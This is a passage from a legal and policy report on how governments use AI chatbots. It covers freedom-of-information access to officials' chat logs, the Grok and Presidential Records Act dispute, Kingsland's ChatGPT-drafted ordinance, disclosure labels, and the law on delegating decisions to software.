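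In Britain and North Carolina, the test is whether the conversation concerned the agency's work, and it plainly did. The company could ask for the log and would be entitled to the warning unless an exemption applied. But the agency would have to rely on the manager to search her own account and hand over everything relevant. The School of Government says the logs of a free chatbot may exist only in a browser's temporary storage or in a personal history that the agency cannot easily export. It advises agencies to require work accounts for work. Following that advice would help a federal agency even more, because an agency platform would save the exchange automatically.

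### Exemptions for deliberation and legal advice

An agency that has kept a log may still be entitled to withhold it. The US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold internal documents that they could also keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. Courts read this to include documents that are both predecisional (written by staff before the agency decided) and deliberative (containing opinions or recommendations rather than plain facts). The purpose is to protect candour, because staff who expect their advice to become public may stop giving it frankly.

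A chatbot has no reputation to protect, so publishing its answers will not make later ones less candid. This weakens the case for withholding them but does not remove it, because an answer usually reveals the question, and officials do have reputations. If requesters could always obtain logs of these exchanges, an official might stop asking for the best case against her own plan. A fair compromise would be to protect the exchange while the decision is pending and release it afterwards. Federal law partly does this. A document generally loses its protection from disclosure if the agency adopts its reasoning, so the manager's two pasted paragraphs might become public while the warning stayed secret.

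The exemption is also limited to communications within or between agencies. Courts have extended it to outside consultants who work for an agency much as an employee would, but in 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to letters from Native American tribes that were pressing their own interests in a dispute over water. An agency would presumably argue that a chatbot is a tool and that its output is the agency's own working paper. A requester could reply that the supplier is an outside company with its own interests. The agency has the better argument for routine questions, but the requester's argument is stronger if the question concerns the regulation of the supplier's industry.

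British authorities can withhold information about government policymaking, or information whose release would inhibit frank advice. They must weigh the public interest in disclosure in both cases, and the argument for secrecy usually weakens once the government has announced its decision. North Carolina gives officials much less protection. In 1992 its Supreme Court declined to read a general exemption for deliberation into the state's public records law and left the matter to the legislature. A federal office in Raleigh could therefore withhold a log of prompts and answers that the city government might have to release.

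Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client. An official who puts a legal question to a chatbot on her own has not consulted a lawyer. Eggers writes in *Can the Government Seize Your AI Prompts?* that in *U.S. v. Heppner*, a case about a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude, the court also relied on the supplier's privacy policy, which permitted disclosure to third parties, including the government. An agency's contract may promise more confidentiality than a consumer account does. The agency would therefore have a weak claim to privilege if its contracts manager typed the question at home, but a stronger one if its lawyer directed the work on a platform with such a contract.

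### What requesters have obtained

The case of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, depended more on cost than on principle. On January 14, 2025, a requester asked Kyle's department for his full ChatGPT history, to be obtained with the supplier's export function. The requester argued that because Kyle had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job, it should not matter whether the account was personal.

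In its *Response* (2025) of February 11, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accepted that it held some of the material but refused to release it. The export contained both Kyle's exchanges as a minister and his private ones, and the Act applied only to those about the department's work. To separate them, staff would have to convert a file of technical data into readable text and go through it. The department estimated that this would exceed the £600 limit for a central government request, equivalent to 24 hours of work. It then suggested a narrower request that it could answer, for a plain text copy of the prompts Kyle had written as secretary of state and the responses to them.

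A request in exactly those words arrived the same day, and the department granted it on March 11 in a second *Response* (2025). The release contains seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of them had the most listeners, why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics simply. He also asked twice what digital inclusion meant.

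The release showed that a minister's chatbot history can be open to the public even when it is mixed with private conversations. It was less useful for tracing the chatbot's influence, because the plain text has no dates and a reader cannot tell whether Kyle asked about small businesses before or after he settled a policy on them. The department also decided which exchanges were official, and the public cannot check the ones it left out.

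On April 1, 2025, a requester tried to fill some of these gaps by asking for chatbot records from government ministers in general, with dates, times, names and any internal policies on chatbot use. *FOI2025-00262* (2025) records that the department refused this request. The request that succeeded had asked for one minister's official conversations in a format the department could easily produce.

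The cost limit has a perverse effect. Kyle mixed private and official use, and the extra time needed to separate them became a reason to refuse the first request. A minister with a separate work account would have found it harder to avoid that request. Requesters who use AI may make the problem worse. The ICO reports that public authorities are receiving AI-drafted requests that are longer, more repetitive and wider in scope. An authority may refuse a request that costs too much to answer, but it must then help the requester to narrow it, as Kyle's department did.

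In the United States, anyone comparing local governments has to request records from each one separately. The journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments. These requests can expose conduct that the official file would not show. In Washington State, for example, a reporter's requests uncovered a log in which a city employee sought contract terms that would exclude a particular bidder.

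Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that has challenged many of the Trump administration's policies, asked federal agencies for the prompts given to AI systems and the outputs. The Department of Veterans Affairs released records confirming that it had used AI to repeal guidance documents. The organisation also received a guide from the General Services Administration on using automation to review policies. Records about how an agency uses AI can reveal a programme the public did not know about, but a court that wanted to know why the department repealed a particular document would also need the prompts and outputs about that document.

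### The president's conversations with Grok

Presidential records fall under a separate law, the Presidential Records Act, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal. A dispute over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has raised the question of how the act applies to AI. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) reports that President Trump spent hours questioning Grok about his presidency and legacy during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025, according to an official who was present. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. US forces captured Maduro on January 3, 2026. AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined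 the operation.

On October 28, 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to Trump about the report. In their letter, published by the House Judiciary Democrats (2026), they asked whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties. They also asserted that any prompts he, his staff or his advisors had submitted to a chatbot for such duties, and the chatbot's answers, belong to the United States, and that the law requires their preservation. They warned that chatbots make errors, that sensitive questions may leak through unsecured systems, and that a supplier can alter a chatbot to suit its own interests. They asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11.

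Their reading of the Act is strong. It covers documentary materials that the president, his immediate staff or his advisors in the Executive Office "created or received" in activities related to official duties. The definition lacks the narrowing second half of the one in the Federal Records Act, so a conversation could be covered even if nobody had saved it in a government system. A question about how a foreign population would respond to a military operation is clearly related to a president's duties, though questions about his legacy might be personal.

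The facts are less certain than the law, because the public reports rest heavily on one official's recollection and do not establish whose account or device was involved or whether any transcript survives. If the conversation took place on Musk's own account, the government might own the record but have no way to produce it. The Act also requires the president to ensure that his deliberations and decisions are adequately documented. An aide could have met part of that duty by writing down what Trump asked and the answers he received.

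The White House's duty to comply with the Presidential Records Act was already in dispute. In April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Act was unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates", according to the ABA Journal, which added that such an opinion does not necessarily carry legal weight. The American Historical Association and other groups sued. On May 20, Judge John D. Bates ruled that the White House must continue to follow the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026).

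His order binds the Executive Office and its staff but not the president or the vice president, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*. That matters for the Grok conversation because an aide who typed questions into a chatbot for Trump would be under a court order to keep them. If Trump typed them himself, only the Act would apply, and his administration says the Act is invalid.

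The administration appealed. It argues that papers created in the White House belong to Trump rather than to the public, according to *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (Johnson, 2026). At a hearing on October 16, the appeals judges pressed its lawyer hard on where a president's authority over his papers would end, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

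In response to Raskin and Garcia, a White House official told Politico that the White House "preserves all required records", as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Trying to Get Hold of Trump's Grok Conversations*. The statement does not address whether any Grok logs exist, and its meaning depends on which records the White House believes it must preserve. If the Act is invalid, as the administration argues, the White House might not have to preserve any of the president's own prompts.

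Raskin and Garcia wrote as their committees' ranking minority members, who can ask for documents but cannot compel anyone to produce them. The committee chairs in the Congress that opens in January 2027 will be able to issue subpoenas, although a president can resist them in court.

Even if the courts uphold the Act and the logs survive, the public cannot request presidential records until about five years after a president leaves office, which for Trump means 2034. He could also restrict some categories of records for up to twelve years after he leaves, including confidential advice between a president and his advisors. A court might eventually have to decide whether a chatbot can be an advisor.

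## Disclosing that AI wrote an official text

A chat log can show who wrote an official text, but the public usually sees it long after the text has taken effect. A disclosure rule requires officials to say, when they issue a law, letter or report, that AI wrote it or helped to write it. Kingsland, Georgia, had no such rule, and its residents learned that ChatGPT had written most of a local ordinance only when a journalist read the city manager's chat history.

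### How Kingsland got its data centre rules

Kingsland has about 20,000 residents and a small staff. Lee Spell, its city manager since 2014, often does work that a larger city would give to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer. When the journalist Steven Hsieh requested chatbot logs from local governments in autumn 2026, some refused and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Spell sent all 1,974 sessions from his ChatGPT account, dating from November 2023 to September 2026. The account was free, and Transformer, which published Hsieh's findings, notes that OpenAI usually reserves its most advanced reasoning models for paying customers.

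In late 2025 Spell had heard talk of a possible data centre in Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found rules proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and on December 23 he told ChatGPT to rewrite them as a new ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It supplied parts including the preamble, the standards for water and noise, and the rules for testing generators.

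Kingsland's council passed the ordinance 3-0 on March 9, 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, one member said they didn't know who had put it together but called it "really good work". Spell had formally submitted the ordinance, but nobody told the council that a chatbot had written it, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

The ordinance confined data centres of more than 100,000 square feet to light and heavy industrial zones. Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial zone, as Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports. The ordinance also let the city manager waive a requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. Georgia law requires a public hearing before zoning decisions, and the city had held none. Spell maintains that this decision may not have needed one.

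Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with a river conservation group, and used ChatGPT the same day to help word his follow-up email. In May the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days and published a notice in which Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight", according to News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The local news site The Current (2026) reported that the businessman withdrew his request after objections, including a plea from the commander of a nearby naval submarine base. Downing (2026) writes in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* that the council later rescinded the ordinance.

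Other Kingsland rules took even less human effort. For an ordinance on water backflow (dirty water running back into the mains), ChatGPT offered to write the full text, a resolution on fees and a guide for staff, and Spell answered "yes" each time. The city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. ChatGPT wrote a policy against discrimination in federally funded programmes from a single prompt, and the city passed it four days later with only the contact details changed. ChatGPT generated a policy on pregnant workers in about 15 seconds.

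Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, and that if ChatGPT produces something that meets his needs without editing, the city will use it as written. This defence has some merit, because an official can read a draft carefully and still leave it unedited, and a city that adopted a standard anti-discrimination policy from a handbook would probably not change much either. It is not possible to tell from the logs how closely Spell read his drafts. The ordinances are stronger evidence against him. The water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee in the backflow package should have been a one-time charge, and did not recognise another of the fees. Whoever reviewed the package did not catch this, and the superintendent, who was best placed to do so, apparently had not checked it.

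### What a label would have changed

Kingsland's residents had reason to complain about several things, and an AI label would have helped with only some of them.

The fee mistake happened because the city didn't read the draft adequately. A label might have prompted a council member to ask who had checked the figures, but the city could have fixed the problem without one by sending the draft to the water superintendent.

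Undisclosed authorship probably did less damage by itself. Council members often vote on texts by staff, consultants or lawyers whose names they never learn. But they could usually assume that someone had spent days on a polished ordinance and had thought about their city. The member who praised the ordinance seems to have assumed this. A chatbot can write a polished text in a minute, so a council that doesn't know how a text was written may trust it more than it should.

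The nonexistent zone shows that the text didn't fit Kingsland. DeKalb's planners had worked on their proposal with the county's water department, the power company, a regional planning body, data centre developers and the public, according to a planning document from DeKalb County (2026). Several of the county's community councils still wanted to defer or reject it. Kingsland used the text without having those discussions. In June 2026, after about a year of debate, DeKalb's commissioners unanimously rejected the proposal, as WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026) reported. Knowing that the ordinance came from an unfinished DeKalb draft would have helped Kingsland's council more than knowing that a chatbot had adapted it, because a member could then have called DeKalb and asked what the objections were.

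Labelling the text as AI-written would not have made up for the missing hearing. Another Georgia county, Jones, rescinded its data centre ordinances in November 2025 because it had not advertised the changes early enough, according to the public broadcaster GPB (2025). State law requires notice in a local newspaper 15 to 45 days before the hearing.

Other elected bodies have also learned about AI drafting late or by accident. In 2023 a councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance on stolen water meters. He presented it to his colleagues unchanged and disclosed its origin only after they had passed it (Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*). In the US Congress, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's use of Claude on language for a defence bill came to light because the chatbot's advice was mistakenly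 pasted into the public record (Wilkins (2026), in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*). In Fulton County, Georgia, two commissioners argued in September 2026 over agenda items that one commissioner said AI had drafted in whole or in part (WSB-TV (2026), in *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds*).

### Letters from Everett and Bellingham

In July 2024 the IT department of Everett, Washington, told staff to label any AI-generated material that they released to outside audiences "for the purpose of public policy decision making". State guidance also called for labels on AI-generated government documents.

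Two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, later obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from Washington cities, mostly from Everett and Bellingham. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, found no disclosure of AI use in any of the records he reviewed. Several of Everett's unlabelled texts were written after the guidance. Sanford did not count how many texts needed a label, so the exact rate of non-compliance is unknown.

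One of these texts was a letter from Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, urging a member of Congress to co-sponsor a bill that would make it easier for police to buy drones. ChatGPT wrote all of it from a three-sentence prompt by a member of her administration. Asking a legislator to back a bill is a very clear case of what the guidance calls "public policy decision making." Franklin told Sanford that people would want to know when a government uses AI, but she could not remember whether her staff had told her about this letter.

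In Bellingham, an assistant to Mayor Kim Lund gave ChatGPT the state's call for grant applications and asked for a letter supporting the Lummi Nation's bid to hire a coordinator for crime victims. About half the sentences in the final letter matched the chatbot's output fully or in part. The Lummi Nation did not get the grant, though nothing suggests the letter was the reason. When an elderly resident wrote that he could not afford his utilities, a Bellingham official pasted his email into ChatGPT and asked for "a sympathetic response", and the reply included "I hear your frustration."

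An ordinance like Kingsland's binds people in the same way whoever wrote it, so its readers mainly need it to be correct. But a grant-maker takes a letter of support as a sign that the mayor cares enough about the project to spend time on it, and a resident takes a sympathetic reply as a sign that someone at city hall has thought about his trouble. If a chatbot wrote the letter and an official barely read it, the reader is misled even if every fact in it is right.

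The logs also contain an example of unlabelled AI text that did no visible harm. Everett's staff used ChatGPT to update the city's comprehensive plan, the long document that guides its development. The chatbot repeatedly got percentages wrong in an analysis of housing costs by race, and it described 29 public comments as worried about growth when a staff member read them as mostly in favour of more housing. Staff noticed and objected both times. The council approved updates that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text, and Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published documents. Franklin's explanation, that many people check such a plan, is plausible. Kingsland's backflow ordinance lacked those checks.

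### Reports with invented sources

Readers of official reports have discovered AI use by looking up references that turned out not to exist. An invented reference may combine a real researcher and a real journal with a made-up title.

In May 2025 a commission chaired by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies the report cited did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as an author of one of them, said she had not written it. The Washington Post then found that some of the report's web links contained fragments of text that OpenAI's software leaves behind when it handles references. The White House spoke of "formatting issues" but did not say whether anyone had used AI. It issued a corrected version and stood by the findings.

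In a similar case, the Australian government recovered part of the roughly A$440,000 it had paid the consultancy Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, which disclosed for the first time that the firm had used an OpenAI model. The firm also repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department that ordered the report said the recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that nobody could rely on recommendations with such foundations.

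In Canada, CBC News found at least 15 citations of nonexistent works in a ten-year plan for schools in Newfoundland and Labrador, published in August 2025. The plan called for teaching the ethical use of AI.

In all three cases outsiders found the errors after publication, although someone in the agency could have found them earlier by looking up each reference. A label disclosing the use of AI would not have replaced that check, but it could have led readers to suspect the references sooner, and it would have made it harder for the White House to treat the errors as a formatting problem. The Australian government could reclaim a fee because it had hired an outside firm, an option that doesn't exist when a minister's own staff invent a source.

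### Federal rules drafted with Gemini

The US Department of Transportation has gone further than these officials by planning to make AI drafting routine. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the department intended to use a version of Google's Gemini to write regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals.

More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. Attendees recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. The presenter then had it generate a notice of proposed rulemaking from a few keywords, but one attendee said the result seemed to lack the text of the regulation. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, with Gemini producing the first version in 20 minutes.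 He said the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and didn't need them to be perfect or even very good.

The plan is partly sensible, because federal rules come with long explanatory preambles, and a lawyer who spends less time on routine passages could spend more on the hard ones. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so there were fewer people to check more drafts. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

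Outsiders have little information about how far the plan has progressed. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Zerzan called the department the first agency fully equipped to draft rules this way, but two federal technology officials doubted that it was leading a wider effort, and one called the claim marketing. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the group Democracy Forward sued four other federal bodies in October 2025, alleging that they had ignored its requests for records about AI in rulemaking.

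The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) took effect on May 27, 2026. It requires the department to publish material information that it relies on for a rule, such as complaints from the public or a summary of them. For rules that would cost the economy at least $100 million a year, the department must also publish an additional notice and give the public another chance to comment. Both steps should help outsiders catch errors, whether a person or Gemini made them. But the duty to publish covers the evidence for a rule, so the department could meet it without revealing how it drafted the text. The general federal law on rulemaking also does not require agencies to name a rule's drafters, even when they are human.

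### Which texts need a disclosure

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest legal duty to disclose. Since August 2, 2026, it has required people and organisations, including public authorities, to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined for a breach.

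California has a narrower law that covers state agencies. If an agency uses generative AI to communicate directly with someone about government services or benefits, it must say so and explain how to reach a human employee. In a letter or email, the notice has to come at the start.

City rules are mostly instructions to staff. Under the City of San Jose's *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines*, employees are to cite their use of generative AI and record it on a city form. The city's mayor, Matt Mahan, has been open about using ChatGPT for talking points (O'Brien, 2025, *Liberal mayor proudly outsources part of his job to ChatGPT*). In June 2026, Atlanta's council passed a resolution to limit the use of AI in the city's public communications after the city had posted AI-generated pictures of smiling teenagers, according to Abusaid (2026), in *‘AI slop’ resolution seeks to reel in city’s use of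 artificial intelligence*.

| Rule | What triggers it | What officials must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Publishing AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless a person reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility | Disclose that AI generated or altered the text |
| California law | A state agency using generative AI to communicate directly with a person about services or benefits | Say so, and explain how to reach a human employee |
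| Everett's 2024 guidance | Releasing AI material to outsiders for public policy decisions | Label it as wholly or partly produced by AI |
| San Jose's guidelines | Using generative AI for city work | Cite the use and record it on a form |

None of the first three would clearly have covered Kingsland's ordinance. Europe's rule might not have applied because the ordinance was mainly meant to bind landowners rather than inform the public. Spell also says that he reviews everything, which would exempt him under that rule if his reading counted as review. California's law covers messages to individuals. Everett's guidance comes closest, but it covers releases to "external audiences", and a city manager could argue that his own council is not an external audience. San Jose's would have applied because it depends on what staff do rather than on who reads the result.

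The European exemption has a good aim, since it rewards officials for checking a text and taking responsibility for it. Its weakness is that only the agency claiming the exemption knows whether anyone checked the text. An agency that relies on it should at least record who reviewed the text and what they changed.

### Whether labels do any good

Mayor Lund told Sanford that she didn't think labels would ultimately be necessary, because AI "is becoming everywhere all the time". She is probably right if correcting a comma with AI triggers a label, since nearly every document would soon carry one and readers would learn nothing from it. Everett's communications manager, Simone Tarver, distinguishes text that AI generates "out of thin air" from text that AI helps to produce from existing documents. That test would require a label on the drone letter but not on a tidied-up email. However, it might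 also exempt Kingsland's ordinance, because ChatGPT worked from DeKalb's draft. A better test would be whether AI supplied any of the substance, such as a rule, a reason, a figure or a source.

Labels may also make people distrust accurate text. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested this on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants found headlines less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false, and it arose because participants took the label to mean that AI had written the whole text without supervision. Describing what the AI did and who checked its work should therefore reduce trust less than a bare "AI-generated" label.

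An experiment with text closer to government writing found no significant loss of trust. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect or how accurate people thought the messages were, although about 95% of those who saw a label believed it. This should reassure officials who fear that a label will make a leaflet less persuasive, but it also suggests that labels won't make readers more careful.

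The loss of trust may be greater when people judge the writer rather than the text. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who said nothing. People whom someone else exposed were trusted even less. Officials therefore have a reason to keep quiet unless they expect a journalist to obtain their logs, which makes voluntary labelling unreliable. Everett's experience is consistent with this. Requiring everyone to disclose would remove some of the disadvantage of being honest.

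None of these experiments tested a city's reply to a resident who can't pay his bills. He might well mind AI authorship more than someone reading about student athletes, because he hoped a person would read his email. But his possible disappointment is a poor reason not to tell him. If knowing that AI wrote the reply would make it worthless to him, the city should have an employee write it.

A harder objection to answer is that agencies can use labels instead of taking responsibility for content. An agency could put "AI may make mistakes" on every report and leave readers to check the facts. Rules requiring human review can also be met without anyone properly checking the text. The AI Governance Institute recommends that a reviewer make at least one documented edit, comment or sign-off before an organisation approves an AI draft. Kingsland's anti-discrimination policy would have met that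 standard because someone had changed the contact details.

A council could ask for a short cover note with every draft ordinance, which would be more useful than a label. The note would identify the existing text the draft came from, the parts AI wrote, and the staff member who checked each part against local law and practice. In Kingsland, Spell would have had to name DeKalb's unfinished proposal as his source and find someone to vouch for the zones and the water fees.

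## Who may lawfully decide: delegation to a machine

A cover note would help Kingsland's council because the council votes on every ordinance, whoever drafted it. Most official decisions never come to a vote, because a statute gives the power to make them to a particular official, such as a minister, a tax commissioner or the head of a permit office. The decision is lawful only if that official makes it or the law lets someone else make it for her. If software has in effect decided, a court can set the decision aside even if the result was sensible.

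Lawyers use the term "delegation" for the transfer of such a power, and the starting rule is that its holder may not delegate it without legal authority. When a legislature chooses a decision-maker, it also chooses who will answer for the decision. Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, warns that people who delegate improperly may "shuffle off responsibility and accountability which is properly theirs". Sales is a UK Supreme Court judge, but he said this in a lecture to government lawyers, so his views do not bind any court.

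The rule has exceptions. A legislature can authorise delegation, and often does. Courts also let British ministers act through their civil servants and US agencies through their subordinates. Taking advice does not count as delegation if the official with the power still makes the decision. Cornerstone Barristers' *Delegation of functions* gives the example of *Lavender*, a 1970 English case in which the housing minister refused permission for mining on farmland under a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because Parliament had given the housing minister the decision and he had let his colleague make it.

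### Whether software can stand in for a civil servant

The exception for civil servants comes from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*, a 1943 case about a factory that the British government requisitioned for the war effort. An official had made the order, and the owners objected that the minister had not considered the matter himself. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* quotes the judge, Lord Greene, who replied that ministers usually leave the use of their powers to "responsible officials of the department". According to the later rulings collected in FTB's *Government Powers* (2020), the official acts as the minister's alter ego. Strictly speaking, then, this is not delegation. The law treats the official's decision as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it.

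The principle does not apply where Parliament wanted the minister to decide in person. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that only the Secretary of State could make such an order. One of its reasons, quoted in Daly's *Escape from Carltona?*, was that the power concerned whether a person "should remain at liberty or be kept in custody", possibly for an indefinite time.

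The *Carltona* principle could arguably be extended to software. It grew out of practical need, since no minister could read every file, and the same need now leads departments to automate. The minister would still answer to Parliament for what the software did, as he does for his staff.

The argument against letting a program decide for a minister is stronger. Lord Greene spoke of "responsible officials", whom a minister can question and discipline. If Parliament asks why the department took a factory, the minister can ask the official who took it, but he cannot get that kind of account from a program. The need to delegate is also weaker than it was in 1943. Most decisions would not have been made if civil servants could not have acted for ministers, but a department that may not automate a decision can still give it to a civil servant.

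Sales concludes that nobody can assume *Carltona* covers an automated system. He also doubts that a statute allowing delegation to a person allows delegation to a machine. This matters for city councils, which rely on such statutes rather than on *Carltona*. He advises any public body to ask first whether it has the legal power to let an automated system decide. That question is seldom serious when a person decides each case with AI as an aid, but it becomes serious when the system decides and staff only monitor it.

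Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols for AI agents can show that someone gave an agent access to a system, but not what legal authority the agent acted under.

### Subordinates, outsiders and advisors in US law

The leading American ruling on delegation to outsiders is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). A 1996 law required established local telephone companies to share parts of their networks with new competitors. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide which parts, considering whether competitors would be impaired without them. The FCC thought the answer varied by market, so it left much of the work to state regulators. The court struck down this arrangement.

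The judges said that an agency may delegate a decision to its own subordinates unless Congress indicated otherwise, because the agency plainly remains responsible. It may not delegate one to an outside body, public or private, without positive evidence that Congress allowed it. When an outsider decides, the court wrote, "lines of accountability may blur", and the outsider may pursue aims that the agency does not share.

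Outsiders can still help in three ways. An agency can make another body's consent a condition of its own, as when the head of a national seashore gave vehicle permits only to drivers who already had one from the neighbouring town. It can also use outsiders to gather facts, or ask them for advice, provided it makes the final decision. It may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions and call them advice. A vague claim to have the last word does not make an unlawful delegation lawful. The FCC, for example, had let companies ask it to review a state's decision, but gave no assurance of when, or even whether, it would reply.

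The court's two categories, subordinates and outsiders, fit software badly. An agency would argue that a program is its own tool and so closer to a subordinate. That argument is convincing for a program the agency wrote to apply its own published rule, but less so for a commercial chatbot, because an outside supplier shapes its advice. The court's reasons for distrusting outsiders apply quite well to such a chatbot.

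The ruling also helps show what counts as gathering facts. The FCC said that the states were only finding facts, but it had given them almost unlimited freedom to define the markets they were examining. By the same distinction, the officer is gathering a fact when she has a chatbot read the width of the pavement off a café's plan, but if she asks it whether the remaining space is "adequate" and copies the answer, she has handed over a judgement that the law gave to her.

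The FCC collects contributions from US telecoms firms to subsidise phone and internet service, and a private company administers the fund. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 2025, challengers argued that the FCC had given its power away to that company. The Court disagreed, 6 to 3, because the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and used the company only for "non-binding advice", according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). Inside Global Tech's *Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of the Universal Service Fund* (2025) adds that the Court described the company as "just doing arithmetic" under the FCC's directions, and noted that the FCC could revise anything the company did.

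The 2004 ruling concerns what a statute allows an agency to do, while the 2025 ruling concerns the Constitution. An agency that consults a chatbot and keeps the final say would probably satisfy the Constitution, but it could still break the statute if its officials approved every output without considering it. Choosing which grants to cancel also requires far more judgment than arithmetic does. Human review would not make the decision lawful if the people consulting the chatbot had no power to decide, as a US court found of officials from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

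### The tax letter that was not a decision

The concern so far has been that a machine made a decision an official should have made. In an Australian case, the court held that nobody had made a decision, even though a machine had produced what looked like one.

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement for A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer authorised to act in the name of a Deputy Commissioner, took the case and telephoned Pintarich. Pintarich understood that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank. Celantano, however, noted that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest.

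Celantano then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. He did not read the letter before it went out, and he could not later explain how one of its sentences got there. In the letter, which bore the Deputy Commissioner's printed name, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by January 30, 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich's accountant later wrote that the bank had lent the money only because of this letter. Pintarich paid on time. The office replied that it was still considering the interest, then refused to cancel most of it, and by August 2015 it was demanding A$361,222.47. In 2016 it cancelled part of the interest.

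In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued before the Federal Court of Australia that the tax office had already used its power to cancel interest when it sent the letter, and could not decide again. All three judges accepted his reading of the letter, but he lost by two to one. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision to cancel interest requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. The officer, Celantano, did not even think he had the power to cancel so much, though he did. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up unlikely to happen very often.

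Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take the act for a decision. Celantano had the authority, was doing his job and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets back a wrong version and signs it unread. That official could not later disown the letter because he had something else in mind. Kerr also thought the majority's picture of a decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already used software for bulk decisions, and he doubted that cases like this would stay rare. *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reported that in October 2018 Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal.

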